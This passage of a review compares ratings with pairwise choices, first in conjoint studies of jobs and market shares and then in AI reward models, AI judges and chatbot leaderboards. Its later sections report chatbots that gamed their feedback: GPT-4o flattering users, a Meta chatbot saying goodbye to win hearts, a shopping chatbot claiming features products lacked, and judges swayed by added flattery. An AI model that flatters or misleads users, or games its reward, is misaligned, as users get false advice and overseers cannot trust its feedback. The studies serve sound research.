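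A survey could also change the decision it is supposed to predict. A student who realizes while answering that location matters more than salary might then choose a job accordingly, making the survey look more accurate than it is. In *Models of Job Preference for Stanford MBA's '78*, Montgomery and Wittink tested whether evaluating hypothetical jobs affected how students decided between real offers. It did not seem to affect how well the researchers could predict which job a student took, although their success in predicting the ranking of the offers differed.

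These early studies left out some attributes whose importance people may not report honestly. In a later survey that Montgomery co-authored, a reputation for ethics and for caring about employees was 95% as important to MBA students as the financial package (Stanford GSB, 2008). The high ranking surprised Montgomery. The earlier studies' successful forecasts are weak support for this figure, because an accurate weight for location does not imply an accurate weight for ethics. Students can choose the ethical employer in a conjoint survey and later accept a better-paid job elsewhere.

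Economists have used hypothetical job choices to study the gender wage gap. *Preference for the Workplace, Investment in Human Capital, and Gender* (Wiswall and Zafar, 2016) found that women would on average give up more pay than men for flexibility and job security, while men would give up more for faster growth in earnings. These preferences were related to the jobs people actually took. That is encouraging, but the relationship could exist even if the survey's estimate of the value of flexibility were twice the true value.

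### Predicting market shares

Green and Srinivasan list several early successes for conjoint forecasts. A study for AT&T forecast that the company would have 8% of the market for data terminals four years after launch, and the actual share was just under 8%. Another study predicted how commuters would react to a surcharge on petrol. When petrol prices rose for other reasons, the use of public transport increased roughly as forecast. A third predicted shares of air travel across the North Atlantic with considerable success.

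Some failed forecasts have probably never been published. Orme and Heft (1999) write in *Predicting Actual Sales with CBC* that few tests are published because companies guard their data and gain nothing by releasing them. A company or consultant that does publish has more reason to report a forecast that came true than one that failed.

Orme and Heft interviewed 600 shoppers in five grocery stores and compared the results with a year of sales from the checkout scanners in the same stores. The shoppers made 15 choices each, among pictures of products from one of three categories. The researchers fitted several models to the choices and used them to predict market shares under eight sets of prices:

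| Model | Average error in share (percentage points) | Correlation with actual shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One set of part-worths for everybody | 4.7 | 0.905 |
| The same, with price effects that vary by brand | 3.9 | 0.951 |
| Six groups of shoppers | 3.1 | 0.967 |
| Six groups, with price effects that vary by brand | 3.3 | 0.967 |
| Separate part-worths for each shopper | 2.9 | 0.973 |

Only the simplest model was significantly worse than any of the others. But models with similar errors can make very different predictions about new products. Orme and Heft compared two models whose errors in predicting existing products differed by less than two points. They asked what would happen if a brand that came in a square bottle also came in a round one, when shoppers hardly cared about the shape. The model with one set of part-worths predicted that the brand's share would rise by 68%, while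 the model with separate part-worths for each shopper predicted 11%. Nobody sold the extra bottle to test these predictions, but 11% is much more believable.

Models that allow for differences between people do better on holdout tasks. Natter and Feurstein (2002), in *Real world performance of choice-based conjoint models*, treat it as an open question whether these models also predict a whole market better. The grocery study suggests that they do, but eight scenarios in five stores are too few to generalise from.

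The conditions were also favourable. Orme and Heft interviewed people in the stores whose sales they were predicting, and picked categories with few brands and no new products. They left out 45 of the 156 weeks of sales data because prices had recently changed. In one category, shoppers stocked up so heavily during promotions that sales rose as much as sixfold. Leaving such weeks out is reasonable because a survey about which product people prefer cannot predict them, but a store manager still has to order enough stock for them.

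### Corrections that can hide errors

A survey shows everyone every product, but in a real market some people have never heard of a product and others can't find it in their shop. Analysts therefore have to correct survey shares for awareness and distribution before comparing them with sales. In one category, premium and discount brands had very different amounts of shelf space, so Orme and Heft predicted the shares of the two groups separately.

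Suppose a survey predicts that 60% of people will choose laptop A and 40% laptop B, but only half the shops stock A. If shoppers who can't find A buy B instead, A gets 60% of sales in half the shops and none in the rest, or 30% overall. An analyst with good distribution figures can make this correction directly.

A shortcut is to raise the value of B in the model until its predicted share matches its actual share of 70%. In the logit model, this takes an extra 1.25 units. Both corrections match current sales, but they give different predictions if A's manufacturer gets it into every shop. Under the first, A's share rises to 60%, while under the second it stays at 30% because the adjustment counts A's poor distribution as a lack of appeal.

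The shortcut would have matched current sales equally well whether the survey had given A 10% or 90%. Green and Srinivasan mention that some analysts adjust their models to fit known shares before simulating changes. This can give a sensible starting point, but the fit is not evidence that the part-worths are right. To test them, the model has to predict something the analyst did not use in the adjustment, such as sales after a price change.

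Adjusting the scale can hide errors in the same way. Actual shares may be more even than the survey predicts because shoppers are less careful than respondents, or because many shops do not stock the favourite. Lowering the scale will improve the fit in both cases, but the forecast for a shop that stocks everything will be right only in the first case. Orme and Heft expected to need to adjust the scale but found that they did not. In the smartwatch study, by contrast, choices three weeks later were much noisier than the survey answers.

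None of these corrections changes the relative weights of the attributes, which may themselves be wrong. In *Reality Check*, Feit, Beltramo and Feinberg point out that weights from choice experiments often differ markedly from those that analysts infer from the market. They estimate a model from survey choices and individual purchase records together. Earlier models of this kind required survey and purchase data from the same people, so that the analyst could assume each person's preferences were the same in both settings. In General Motors' experience, recruiting such people takes more effort than commercial research allows. But firms like GM usually have purchase records for individual customers, which the new method can use. It makes the survey weights more consistent with the market, which is an improvement if the market is the better guide to what people value.

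### When sales are a poor guide to values

Sales data are not always a better guide than conjoint surveys to what people value. In the proceedings of a 2019 Sawtooth Software conference, James Pitcher, Bradley Taylor and Dan Kelly of the market research firm GfK compared the two for technology products in several countries. The importances of brand, price and features were fairly similar, with 54% differing by no more than 10 percentage points. The two sources gave brands the same rank 45% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The brand order was identical for televisions in Britain, but among laptop brands in Germany, Apple was the most attractive in the sales data and the least attractive in the survey.

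The researchers suggest several reasons. Shops may have given Apple products better positions and more help from sales staff. People may also have bought Apple because they knew little about the alternatives, whereas the survey listed every product's features and prices side by side. In both cases, the survey results are arguably closer to what well-informed buyers would want. But some buyers already owned an iPhone and wanted a laptop that worked with it, which is a good reason to choose Apple that the survey did not capture. The survey also covered only six features, while the sales model covered up to 40. However, the sales model could not fully separate the effect of Apple's brand from that of its products' features.

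The surveys and the sales data disagreed more about price. Price elasticity is the percentage by which sales change when the price changes by 1%. The surveys gave higher elasticities in every category, and across 38 products the two sets of estimates were uncorrelated. Either set could be wrong. Many of the products' regular prices had moved by less than 5% in six months, which makes elasticity hard to estimate from sales. Shoppers also had fewer alternatives in a single shop than in the survey, and often did not know what other products cost, so the lower elasticities in the sales data do not show that buyers are indifferent to price. A manufacturer planning next month's prices should still allow for shoppers' limited knowledge of other prices.

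Habit causes a similar problem. Suppose 100 shoppers see no difference between two brands of coffee at the same price, but 30 of them always pick up brand A without looking. The other 70 split evenly, so A sells 65 packets and B sells 35. When B's price falls by $1, 51 of the 70 attentive shoppers buy it, and A still sells 49 packets. Fitting a logit model to these sales would give brand A a value about 94 cents higher than brand B's, although nobody prefers it. A survey in which all 100 people compared the brands would show no difference between them, and would look wrong when checked against sales.

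Habit changes the relative weights, which extra noise does not, so adjusting the scale can't correct it. The 93-cent estimate is useful for predicting next week's sales but misleading for deciding which coffee to give people. Huber objects that hasty survey choices are the wrong target for a firm that wants satisfied customers, and this objection applies equally to hasty purchases.

The Swiss votes are a better standard in some ways, since voters had a leaflet about each applicant and the result mattered. But the votes also revealed discrimination by origin, which the Swiss constitution prohibits. Some survey respondents who accepted every applicant were probably not paying attention. Others may have been stating a principle they believed in but would not have followed when voting. For those people, a format that predicted votes more accurately would be a worse measure of their principles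 because it would pick up more of their prejudices.

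## Experiments comparing ratings and pairwise choices of AI outputs

Companies that build AI chatbots also need to learn what people value, and they collect three main kinds of feedback. Paid annotators score answers one at a time, often from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7, or they see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Users can rate an answer on a two-point scale by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. An AI model can also replace the annotators at a much lower cost.

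The company uses this feedback to train a reward model, which then scores new answers. With scores, the reward model learns to predict them by least squares. With choices, training fits the Bradley–Terry model by maximum likelihood, with an answer's reward in place of a profile's value. With thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, the reward model estimates the probability of a thumbs-up. The company then trains the chatbot to write answers with high rewards, or has it write many answers and keeps the one with the highest reward.

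Developers also use ratings and pairwise choices to test finished chatbots. A leaderboard can rank chatbots by their average rating or by applying the Bradley–Terry model to the pairwise choices. AI answers have no predefined attributes and levels, so most of the experiments below compare overall verdicts rather than attribute weights.

### Scores and choices disagreed in six pairs out of ten

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), an early comparison, used 500 pairs of answers written by Alpaca-7B, a small open model, to a wide range of prompts. Thirteen workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk scored the answers one at a time from 1 to 7. Thirteen others saw the answers in pairs and chose the better one or called them equal. Both groups had the same instructions, to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness as well as their own judgment.

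The researchers combined the answers of three workers per item and turned the scores into preferences, so that the answer with the higher score counted as preferred. The result differed from the choices in 59.4% of the pairs. The table shows the share of pairs in each combination:

| | Chosen as equal | Answer 1 chosen | Answer 2 chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal scores | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
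| Answer 1 scored higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Answer 2 scored higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The scores and the choices favoured opposite answers in only 14.2% of the pairs. In another 45%, one group of workers called the answers equal and the other did not.

### How much could ties and noise produce?

Suppose first that nobody made mistakes and that ties occurred only when the difference was too small to report. Every pair tied in the choices would then also be tied in the scores. Since 40.8% of the pairs tied in the scores and 30.9% in the choices, the two would differ in about 10% of the pairs.

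But the workers often disagreed with each other. When Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth worker's choices with the majority of the other three, they agreed 62.7% of the time, counting half a point when only one side declared a tie. By the same count, scores and choices agreed 63.1% of the time (40.6% full agreement plus half of 45%). Asking another person to choose therefore produced no more agreement than asking other people to score.

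This comparison is a little too kind to the scores, because a group of three is steadier than a single worker. Assuming bell-shaped errors, and scores as reliable as choices, two groups of three that differed only in noise and in how often they declared ties would disagree in roughly 55% of pairs. The remaining four points or so could be an effect of the format, but with 500 pairs they are within the margin of error. (Two sets of answers that had nothing to do with each other would have disagreed in 67%.)

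Other details point to noise. A single worker's score differed from the average of the other three by 1.08 points, while the gap between two answers with different scores was typically only 1.3 to 1.6 points. The gap was smaller in pairs where the choices disagreed with the scores, as one would expect if close calls cause most of the disagreements.

Some of these workers may have had no firm preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares feedback for AI training with opinion surveys in which people gave essentially random answers when asked the same question months apart. The paper acknowledges that people often have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and its concern is more with open-ended questions and questions of value.

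Bansal and colleagues also had both answers in a pair scored side by side. These scores implied a different preference from the original single scores in 58% of 500 comparisons, about the same as the disagreement between scores and choices. Both methods used scores, so this looks like a large effect of joint versus separate evaluation. But the paper does not report how often a second round of single scores would have disagreed with the first, or whether people or an AI model gave the side-by-side scores.

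The workers' explanations suggest that whether people score or compare answers can sometimes change what they look for. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question using the word "peeling", with a long list of rules to follow. Neither answer contained a blank. Two of the three people who compared the answers preferred the longer one, and one of them called the other answer boring. The people who scored each answer on its own went through the rules, and they gave the longer answer 2, 1 and 2 and the shorter one 4, 4 and 5. The paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, in which dense answers do better in scores and accuracy matters more in choices, so it would be unwise to generalise from such examples.

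### The winner depended on the format of the test

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on scores and another on choices. This feedback came from GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT, because human feedback would have cost too much. For each of 553 new prompts, Alpaca wrote 64 answers and each reward model picked one. Human judges compared these with answers from an older OpenAI model, either by choosing or by scoring. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate:

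| How people judged | Reward model trained on scores | Reward model trained on choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By choosing | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| By scoring | +5.0 | +4.3 |

A developer who tested with pairwise choices would have concluded that choices make much better training data, while one who tested with ratings would have seen hardly any difference. Finkbeiner made the same objection to holdout choices in conjoint analysis. But the standard error of each win rate is about two points, so chance could explain much of the pattern.

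### The same annotators, scoring and then choosing

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) at Nvidia avoided several of these problems in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. They wanted to know which kind of feedback trains a better reward model when the prompts and answers are the same. Their annotators saw a prompt with two answers, scored each on a five-point scale for helpfulness and other qualities, and then compared the two on a six-level scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". Annotators could not call the answers equal, but they could reject both as invalid.

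Here the two kinds of feedback agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness scores and the strength of preference. This is probably an upper limit, because an annotator who has just given one answer a 4 and the other a 2 is unlikely to prefer the second. Wang and colleagues also kept only the three most similar comparisons for each pair and dropped the pairs on which even those differed widely. Before this filtering, annotators agreed only moderately on the comparisons (0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

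The comparisons added information to the ratings. Among pairs whose two answers had the same helpfulness score, 45.5% still had a preferred answer, which fits Evangelidis's point that rating scales are coarse.

The researchers trained reward models on each kind of feedback and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A model gets a prompt right if it gives the better answer the higher reward.

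| Training data | RewardBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Helpfulness scores | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, using only which answer won | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, giving strong preferences more weight | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness scores first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |
| The same, after a further adjustment to the model | 94.1 |

Scores and weighted comparisons did equally well, within the margin of error (they differed by 0.3 points). Ignoring the strength of preference reduced performance more than switching formats did. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the answers. In early experiments, they also converted the scores into choices, as Hensher and colleagues recommend for conjoint data, and got worse reward models.

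Combining the two kinds of feedback worked best, as in the refrigerator study, but in both cases the combined model had more answers to learn from. RewardBench is itself a set of comparisons, many of them with a correct answer, so it is a poor measure of how well a reward model reflects people's tastes.

Scores are more useful than comparisons when a developer needs to know whether an answer is good enough. In the logit formula used for comparisons, only differences between rewards matter, so a reward of 2 has no meaning by itself. Annotators who must pick one of two AI answers also have no "none" option, which would provide a baseline. The best reward model trained on comparisons gave rewards from −33.5 to 2.7, while models trained on scores gave rewards roughly between 0 (not helpful) and 4 (perfectly helpful).

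### Experts in design and search

In *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues, 2026), 28 creative professionals judged AI-generated web pages, apps, advertisements, brand images and product videos. They compared every pair of outputs for a prompt and also scored outputs for how well they followed the prompt, how usable they were and how good they looked. The study collected 5,940 choices and 5,940 scores.

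The separate scores show differences that a single choice would hide. When the task was to refine an advertising image, two models scored almost the same for following the prompt (4.00 and 4.03) but differed on looks (3.90 and 2.97). The professionals also agreed more about whether an output followed the prompt than about how it looked. Hopkins and colleagues regard the disagreement about looks as real differences in taste. If they are right, calculations like the one above overstate how careless annotators are, because they treat all disagreement as noise.

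How assessors prepare can affect which AI answers they prefer. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) reports a result from TREC, an annual evaluation of search technology, for two systems that write answers from retrieved documents. One system covered more of the points a good answer should contain. In a first batch of 17 topics, human assessors compared the answers as a whole and preferred the other system by a clear margin, choosing it on 13 topics. In a second batch of 25 topics, the assessors first had to list the important facts from the documents, and they then preferred the system with better coverage.

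The topics also changed between the batches, so the list of facts may not have caused the result. But the result resembles the effect of the warm-up in the refrigerator study. If the list changed the verdict, two developers who both collect pairwise choices could reach opposite conclusions because only one of them makes annotators check the facts first.

### AI judges are easier to distract when they compare

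AI judges have no tastes, and their errors may differ from people's, so these results need separate treatment. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, GPT-3.5's scores and choices disagreed in 58% of 42,000 comparisons, about as often as the human workers' did. Almost all of this disagreement came from ties, with outright reversals in only 9%. In a smaller test, GPT-4's scores and choices disagreed in 50% of comparisons.

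GPT-3.5 also preferred the system trained on the format it was using to judge. In a version with a different type of reward model, the system trained on scores won 47.7% to 42.0% when GPT-3.5 judged by scoring, but lost 43.9% to 47.3% when it judged by comparing. This is less surprising than the human result because GPT-3.5 had supplied the training data, so a reward model trained on its choices learned to predict its choices.

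Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether irrelevant features sway AI judges more in one format than in the other. They used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers from six chatbots, and four open models as judges. Each judge first evaluated a pair of answers. Another AI model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions to leave the facts and any errors alone, and the judge evaluated the pair again. The table shows how often the losing answer now won, averaged over the four judges:

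| Feature added to the losing answer | Judges comparing two answers | Judges scoring one at a time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assertiveness | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Length and complex language | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| Flattery | 34.9% | 9.7% |

The larger judges were no more resistant than the smaller ones. A neutral rewording might also have flipped some verdicts, so these features may not be responsible for the full 35%.

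A judge can have a low flip rate without being accurate, since one that gives every answer a 5 never changes its verdict. Tripathi and colleagues therefore ran a second test with 400 prompts that included formatting rules a computer can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. When both answers followed all the rules, the correct verdict was a tie. Judges that scored each answer separately gave a tie 85 to 93% of the time. Judges that compared the two answers gave a tie only 2 to 7% of the time, although the prompt allowed ties.

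Another part of the test is evidence against bluntness as the explanation. The researchers paired a correct answer with one that broke one, two or three of the rules and had been rewritten to sound more assertive. Judges who scored each answer separately still picked out the correct one about as often as before the rewriting, but judges who compared the two answers became much less accurate, especially when the bad answer broke only one or two rules.

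A developer could exploit this weakness by making a chatbot's answers more assertive. When Tripathi and colleagues did this for the three lowest-ranked chatbots, the chatbots rose sharply in a ranking based on comparisons and moved less in one based on scores.

In other studies, AI judges did better with comparison or showed no significant difference. *WebDevJudge* (2025) found that AI judges evaluating web pages agreed with the reference verdicts more often when they compared two pages than when they graded one. In *MENLO* (2025), which covers 47 languages, AI judges graded answers better when they saw two together, even though they still scored each one separately. Showing both answers helped more than adding examples of graded answers. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant difference between the formats.

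These findings can all be true because seeing two answers side by side makes small differences easier to detect. This helps if the differences are real and hurts if someone has added them to impress the judge. The studies that favour comparison used ordinary answers, while Tripathi and colleagues altered theirs to impress the judge. Training a chatbot on a judge's verdicts is closer to the second case, because the chatbot learns to write whatever the judge rewards.

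Tripathi and colleagues did not test whether people are equally easy to distract. The human workers in the 2023 study, at least, did not favour longer answers when comparing, since the chosen and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words.

### Thumbs-up buttons and a chatbot that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

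OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

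This is not strong evidence against thumbs ratings in particular. The update changed several other things, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and the account doesn't compare the model with and without the thumbs reward. OpenAI did not detect the problem from pairwise choices either. Before the launch, it tested the update on a small number of users and got good results on thumbs ratings, side-by-side comparisons and usage. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the users seemed to like it.

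OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. On that view, the problem was the timing of the feedback, and a different feedback button would not have helped.

### What happens when a chatbot learns to collect hearts

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta ran the controlled experiment that OpenAI's account lacks. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, they used the heart emoji that people can attach to an answer from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one answer in a thousand gets a heart.

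They first checked whether people's feedback on their first day predicts whether they still use the chatbot in the second week. People whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same increase in the share of thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in the share of thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These figures adjust for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but giving more hearts may not cause people to stay, because people who like the chatbot will both give hearts and come back.

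Han and colleagues then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight hearts had in the reward. The rest of the reward came from a safety model and a helpfulness model, both trained on annotators' pairwise choices. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per 100,000 answers | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
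| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 110 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 128 | −16% | 2.8% |

Giving hearts more weight in training led to more hearts but lower helpfulness scores. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so answers containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to get one. The chatbot therefore learned to say goodbye, and the version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said it repeatedly while the user was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

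Users therefore favored different qualities when giving hearts than annotators did when choosing between responses. The format is only one possible reason, because the annotators were also different people, following guidelines and judging different prompts. The drop in helpfulness does not show that users were worse off, since the helpfulness score is a prediction of what annotators would choose. The live test's results included the number of hearts but not whether people kept using the chatbot. The link between hearts and continued use was measured before anyone had trained the chatbot to collect hearts, so it may not hold afterwards.

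### Satisfaction before and after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, asked people again later, but their experiment varied the timing of feedback rather than its format. They trained two versions of a shopping chatbot on pairwise choices made by an AI judge. For one version, the judge chose between two conversations as soon as the simulated customer had decided, and for the other, it chose after learning how the purchase had turned out.

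Two hundred people then shopped with one version or the other. Each had a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, and had to ask the chatbot which products met it. They rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 after deciding what, if anything, to buy. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, and they could return it. Everyone then gave a second rating.

| Chatbot trained on choices made | First rating | Second rating | Regretted the decision |
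| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the outcome | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| After the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were almost the same, so a company that looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer either one. The chatbot trained on immediate choices had learned to please customers by claiming that products had features they lacked. Pairwise choices, used here without thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, did not prevent this because the judge could not tell from either conversation that the claim was false.

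This is close to the test suggested by Huber's laptop question, in which people live with the result before judging the method. To compare formats this way, researchers would train one chatbot on ratings and another on choices, then ask users some weeks later how well the advice had worked. Bansal and colleagues trained systems on both formats but collected judgments only of the answers themselves, while Liang and colleagues waited for the outcome but trained only on choices.

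## Inferring the weights people give to qualities of AI outputs

A reward model gives each answer a single number, which does not show whether the answer scored well for being accurate, friendly or long. Developers need to know which qualities raise the score, because a chatbot trained on it will produce more of them. Conjoint analysis addresses the same kind of problem, and the usual reward model for pairwise choices has the same formula as conjoint models of choices.

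### The same formula as choice-based conjoint

In the Bradley–Terry model, every answer has a strength p greater than zero. The probability that a judge prefers answer i to answer j is

p(i) / (p(i) + p(j))

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers can write the strength as exp(r), where the reward r can take any value. The probability then becomes exp(r(i)) / (exp(r(i)) + exp(r(j))), which is the two-option logit formula. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) derives this formula from random utility, as choice modellers do.

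Unlike chatbot answers, the options in a conjoint study have attributes that the researcher sets in advance and tells respondents, such as a laptop's price of $900 or $1,200. Annotators have to judge a quality like the warmth of a chatbot's answer from the text. The reward model turns that text into a reward without listing the answer's qualities or their weights, so an analyst who wants the weights has to measure the qualities afterwards.

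The qualities of AI outputs also tend to vary together. Long answers usually contain more lists and bold text than short ones, and may well be more complete, whereas a conjoint design makes brand and price vary independently.

### An accurate answer and a warm one

Suppose an analyst can measure accuracy and warmth in equal units. In ratings, a unit of accuracy adds 1.0 to an answer's value and a unit of warmth adds 0.8. In choices, the weights are 2.0 for accuracy and 1.0 for warmth. Answer X is one unit more accurate than answer Y, and Y is 1.5 units warmer than X.

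| Source of the weights | X's advantage in accuracy | Y's advantage in warmth | Better answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ratings | 1 × 1.0 = 1.0 | 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 | Y |
| Choices | 1 × 2.0 = 2.0 | 1.5 × 1.0 = 1.5 | X |

With the choice weights, X leads by 0.5, and the logit formula predicts that 62% of people will choose it. The two formats produce different winners because a unit of warmth is worth 0.8 units of accuracy in the ratings and only 0.5 in the choices. Y therefore needs to be more than 1.25 units warmer than X to win with the rating weights, and more than 2 units warmer with the choice weights. A difference in scale cannot explain the disagreement, because Y stays ahead if we multiply both rating weights by the same positive number.

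Training can make a chatbot always give the answer that a narrow majority prefers. If the company has its chatbot write both answers and keeps the one with the higher reward, every user gets X, even though 38% of people would have chosen Y.

Correlated qualities cause a different problem. Suppose that in every pair annotators see, the more accurate answer is also warmer by the same amount. We can then infer only the sum of the two weights, 3.0. Weights of 2.0 for accuracy and 1.0 for warmth fit the data. So do 3.0 and 0, which put X ahead by 3.0, and 1.5 and 1.5, which put Y ahead by 0.75. More pairs of the same kind would not help. Real correlations are weaker than this, so the weights can be estimated, but imprecisely.

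Correlations between qualities can also change once training starts. PsyPost's *Training AI chatbots to be warm and empathetic* reports on research that linked training for warmth to lower accuracy and more agreement with false beliefs. Weights estimated from answers that were both warm and accurate would be a poor guide to how people value a chatbot that has become warmer but less accurate.

### What wins votes in a chatbot arena

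The simplest way to estimate weights is to add measured qualities to the Bradley–Terry regression. LMSYS (2024), which ran the leaderboard now called LMArena, did this to separate the style of a chatbot's answers from its strength. Its regression predicts each vote from which two chatbots wrote the answers and how the answers differ in length and formatting.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, used the method on 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a similar site that the French government operates. They left out ties and measured only the text that users could see when they voted. The table shows how much the odds of winning rise when one answer has more of a quality than the other, by one standard deviation of the differences:

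| Quality | Tested alone | With the other formatting | With length and language too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bold text | +27% | +19% | +11% |
| Headers | +22% | +9% | +7% |
| Lists | +17% | +7% | +2% |
| Emoji | +9% | +4% | +3% |
| Code blocks | +5% | +1% | +2% |
| Length | – | – | +8% |
| Variety of vocabulary | – | – | +17% |

(The last column uses the 127,092 votes with complete measurements.)

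These effects are modest. An 11% increase in the odds raises a 50% chance of winning to 52.6%. The estimates also depend heavily on which other variables are in the regression. Between the first column and the last, the estimated effect of bold text falls by more than half, and that of lists falls almost to zero. The additive model seems adequate, since none of the ten interactions between formatting features remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

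Much of the apparent effect of bold text comes from differences between chatbots. Zilinskas and colleagues estimated the effect at 11% when they accounted for which chatbot had written each answer, and at 29% when they did not. A chatbot that writes better answers may also use more bold text, and the estimate for bold text then includes some of the effect of the better answers.

Bold text also mattered less to people who voted after several questions (3%) than to those who voted after one (16%), while the effect of varied vocabulary hardly differed between the two groups. This resembles how brand mattered less as people answered more choice questions. But users decide how long to continue, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

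LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* gives length a coefficient of 0.24 and headers 0.03. In the French data, the two effects are nearly equal. The analyses measure the qualities differently and control for different things, so the difference is not good evidence that French users care less about length. When LMArena also adjusted for sentiment and emoji, chatbots with a strong emotional style, such as Grok-3, fell in the ranking, and more neutral ones, such as Claude 3.7, rose.

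Researchers have added more specific qualities in the same way. *Search Arena* (2025) includes the number and sources of citations in a regression on over 12,000 votes. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) analyses 12,249 comparisons made by researchers. Both chatbots in each comparison worked from the same retrieved documents, which removes one reason why an answer with more citations might also have better content.

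Regressions of this kind do not show whether formatting is a bias or a sign of quality. Zilinskas and colleagues tried to find out by comparing the rankings with benchmarks of capability. The raw ranking correlated at 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of what models can do. The correlation fell to 0.70 when they adjusted for formatting, and to 0.64 when they also adjusted for length and language. The adjustments therefore showed no sign of bringing the ranking closer to capability, though the comparison covered only 38 models.

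*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that clinical answers with higher Bradley–Terry scores, which measure preference, tended to do worse on safety-critical criteria. The preferred answers were also longer.

### Rewriting answers one quality at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, came closer to a conjoint design by creating the differences between answers. They had an AI model rewrite an answer to be longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping everything else the same. The model then rewrote that version to remove the added quality, so that both answers in the pair were rewrites. For each quality, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

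The researchers gave the same pairs to four reward models and three AI judges. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39% of cases. The reward models disagreed with people most often on jargon and vagueness, more than half the time, and least often on lists, about 15% of the time. People chose the flattering answer about half the time, and the AI judges chose it 75 to 85% of the time.

The reward models seem to have learned this from their training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators had chosen that answer 54% of the time, and when only one contained a list, they had chosen it 66% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, however, more of the added quality made people slightly less likely to prefer an answer (an average correlation of −0.12 across the five qualities) and made a reward model more likely to prefer it (+0.36). Jargon probably accompanies expertise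 in ordinary answers, and training a reward model only on ordinary answers doesn't teach it to distinguish the two.

Even a small preference in the data can have large effects. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that one of the chatbots it trained with reward models wrote much longer answers than its reward model had seen in training. The paper suggests that the chatbot may have exploited a slight preference for length in the training data. In conjoint terms, the reward model was extrapolating far beyond the levels in the survey.

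Rewriting an answer to change one quality can change others too, whereas raising a price from $900 to $1,200 changes only the price. For example, making an answer vaguer also removes information, so people who dislike the vague version may be reacting to the missing facts rather than the vagueness. The sample size also limits precision. With 100 pairs per quality, each percentage from the human data has a standard error of up to five percentage points.

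### Letting a program find the qualities

All these studies can find only the qualities that researchers thought of measuring. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a method that finds qualities in the data without researchers specifying them first, and used it on seven feedback datasets.

First, a program turns both answers in a pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, then learns to express these differences using 32 features, of which about four apply to any one pair. An AI model describes each feature in words, based on pairs in which the feature is strong, and a check discards descriptions that don't fit new pairs. Finally, a logistic regression estimates how each feature affects the choice when the answers are equally long.

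These are some of the effects on an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points:

| Source of the feedback | Quality of the answer | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's annotators) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
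| PRISM (conversations about values) | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment (also about values) | Suggests practical steps instead of a change of mindset | +17 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |

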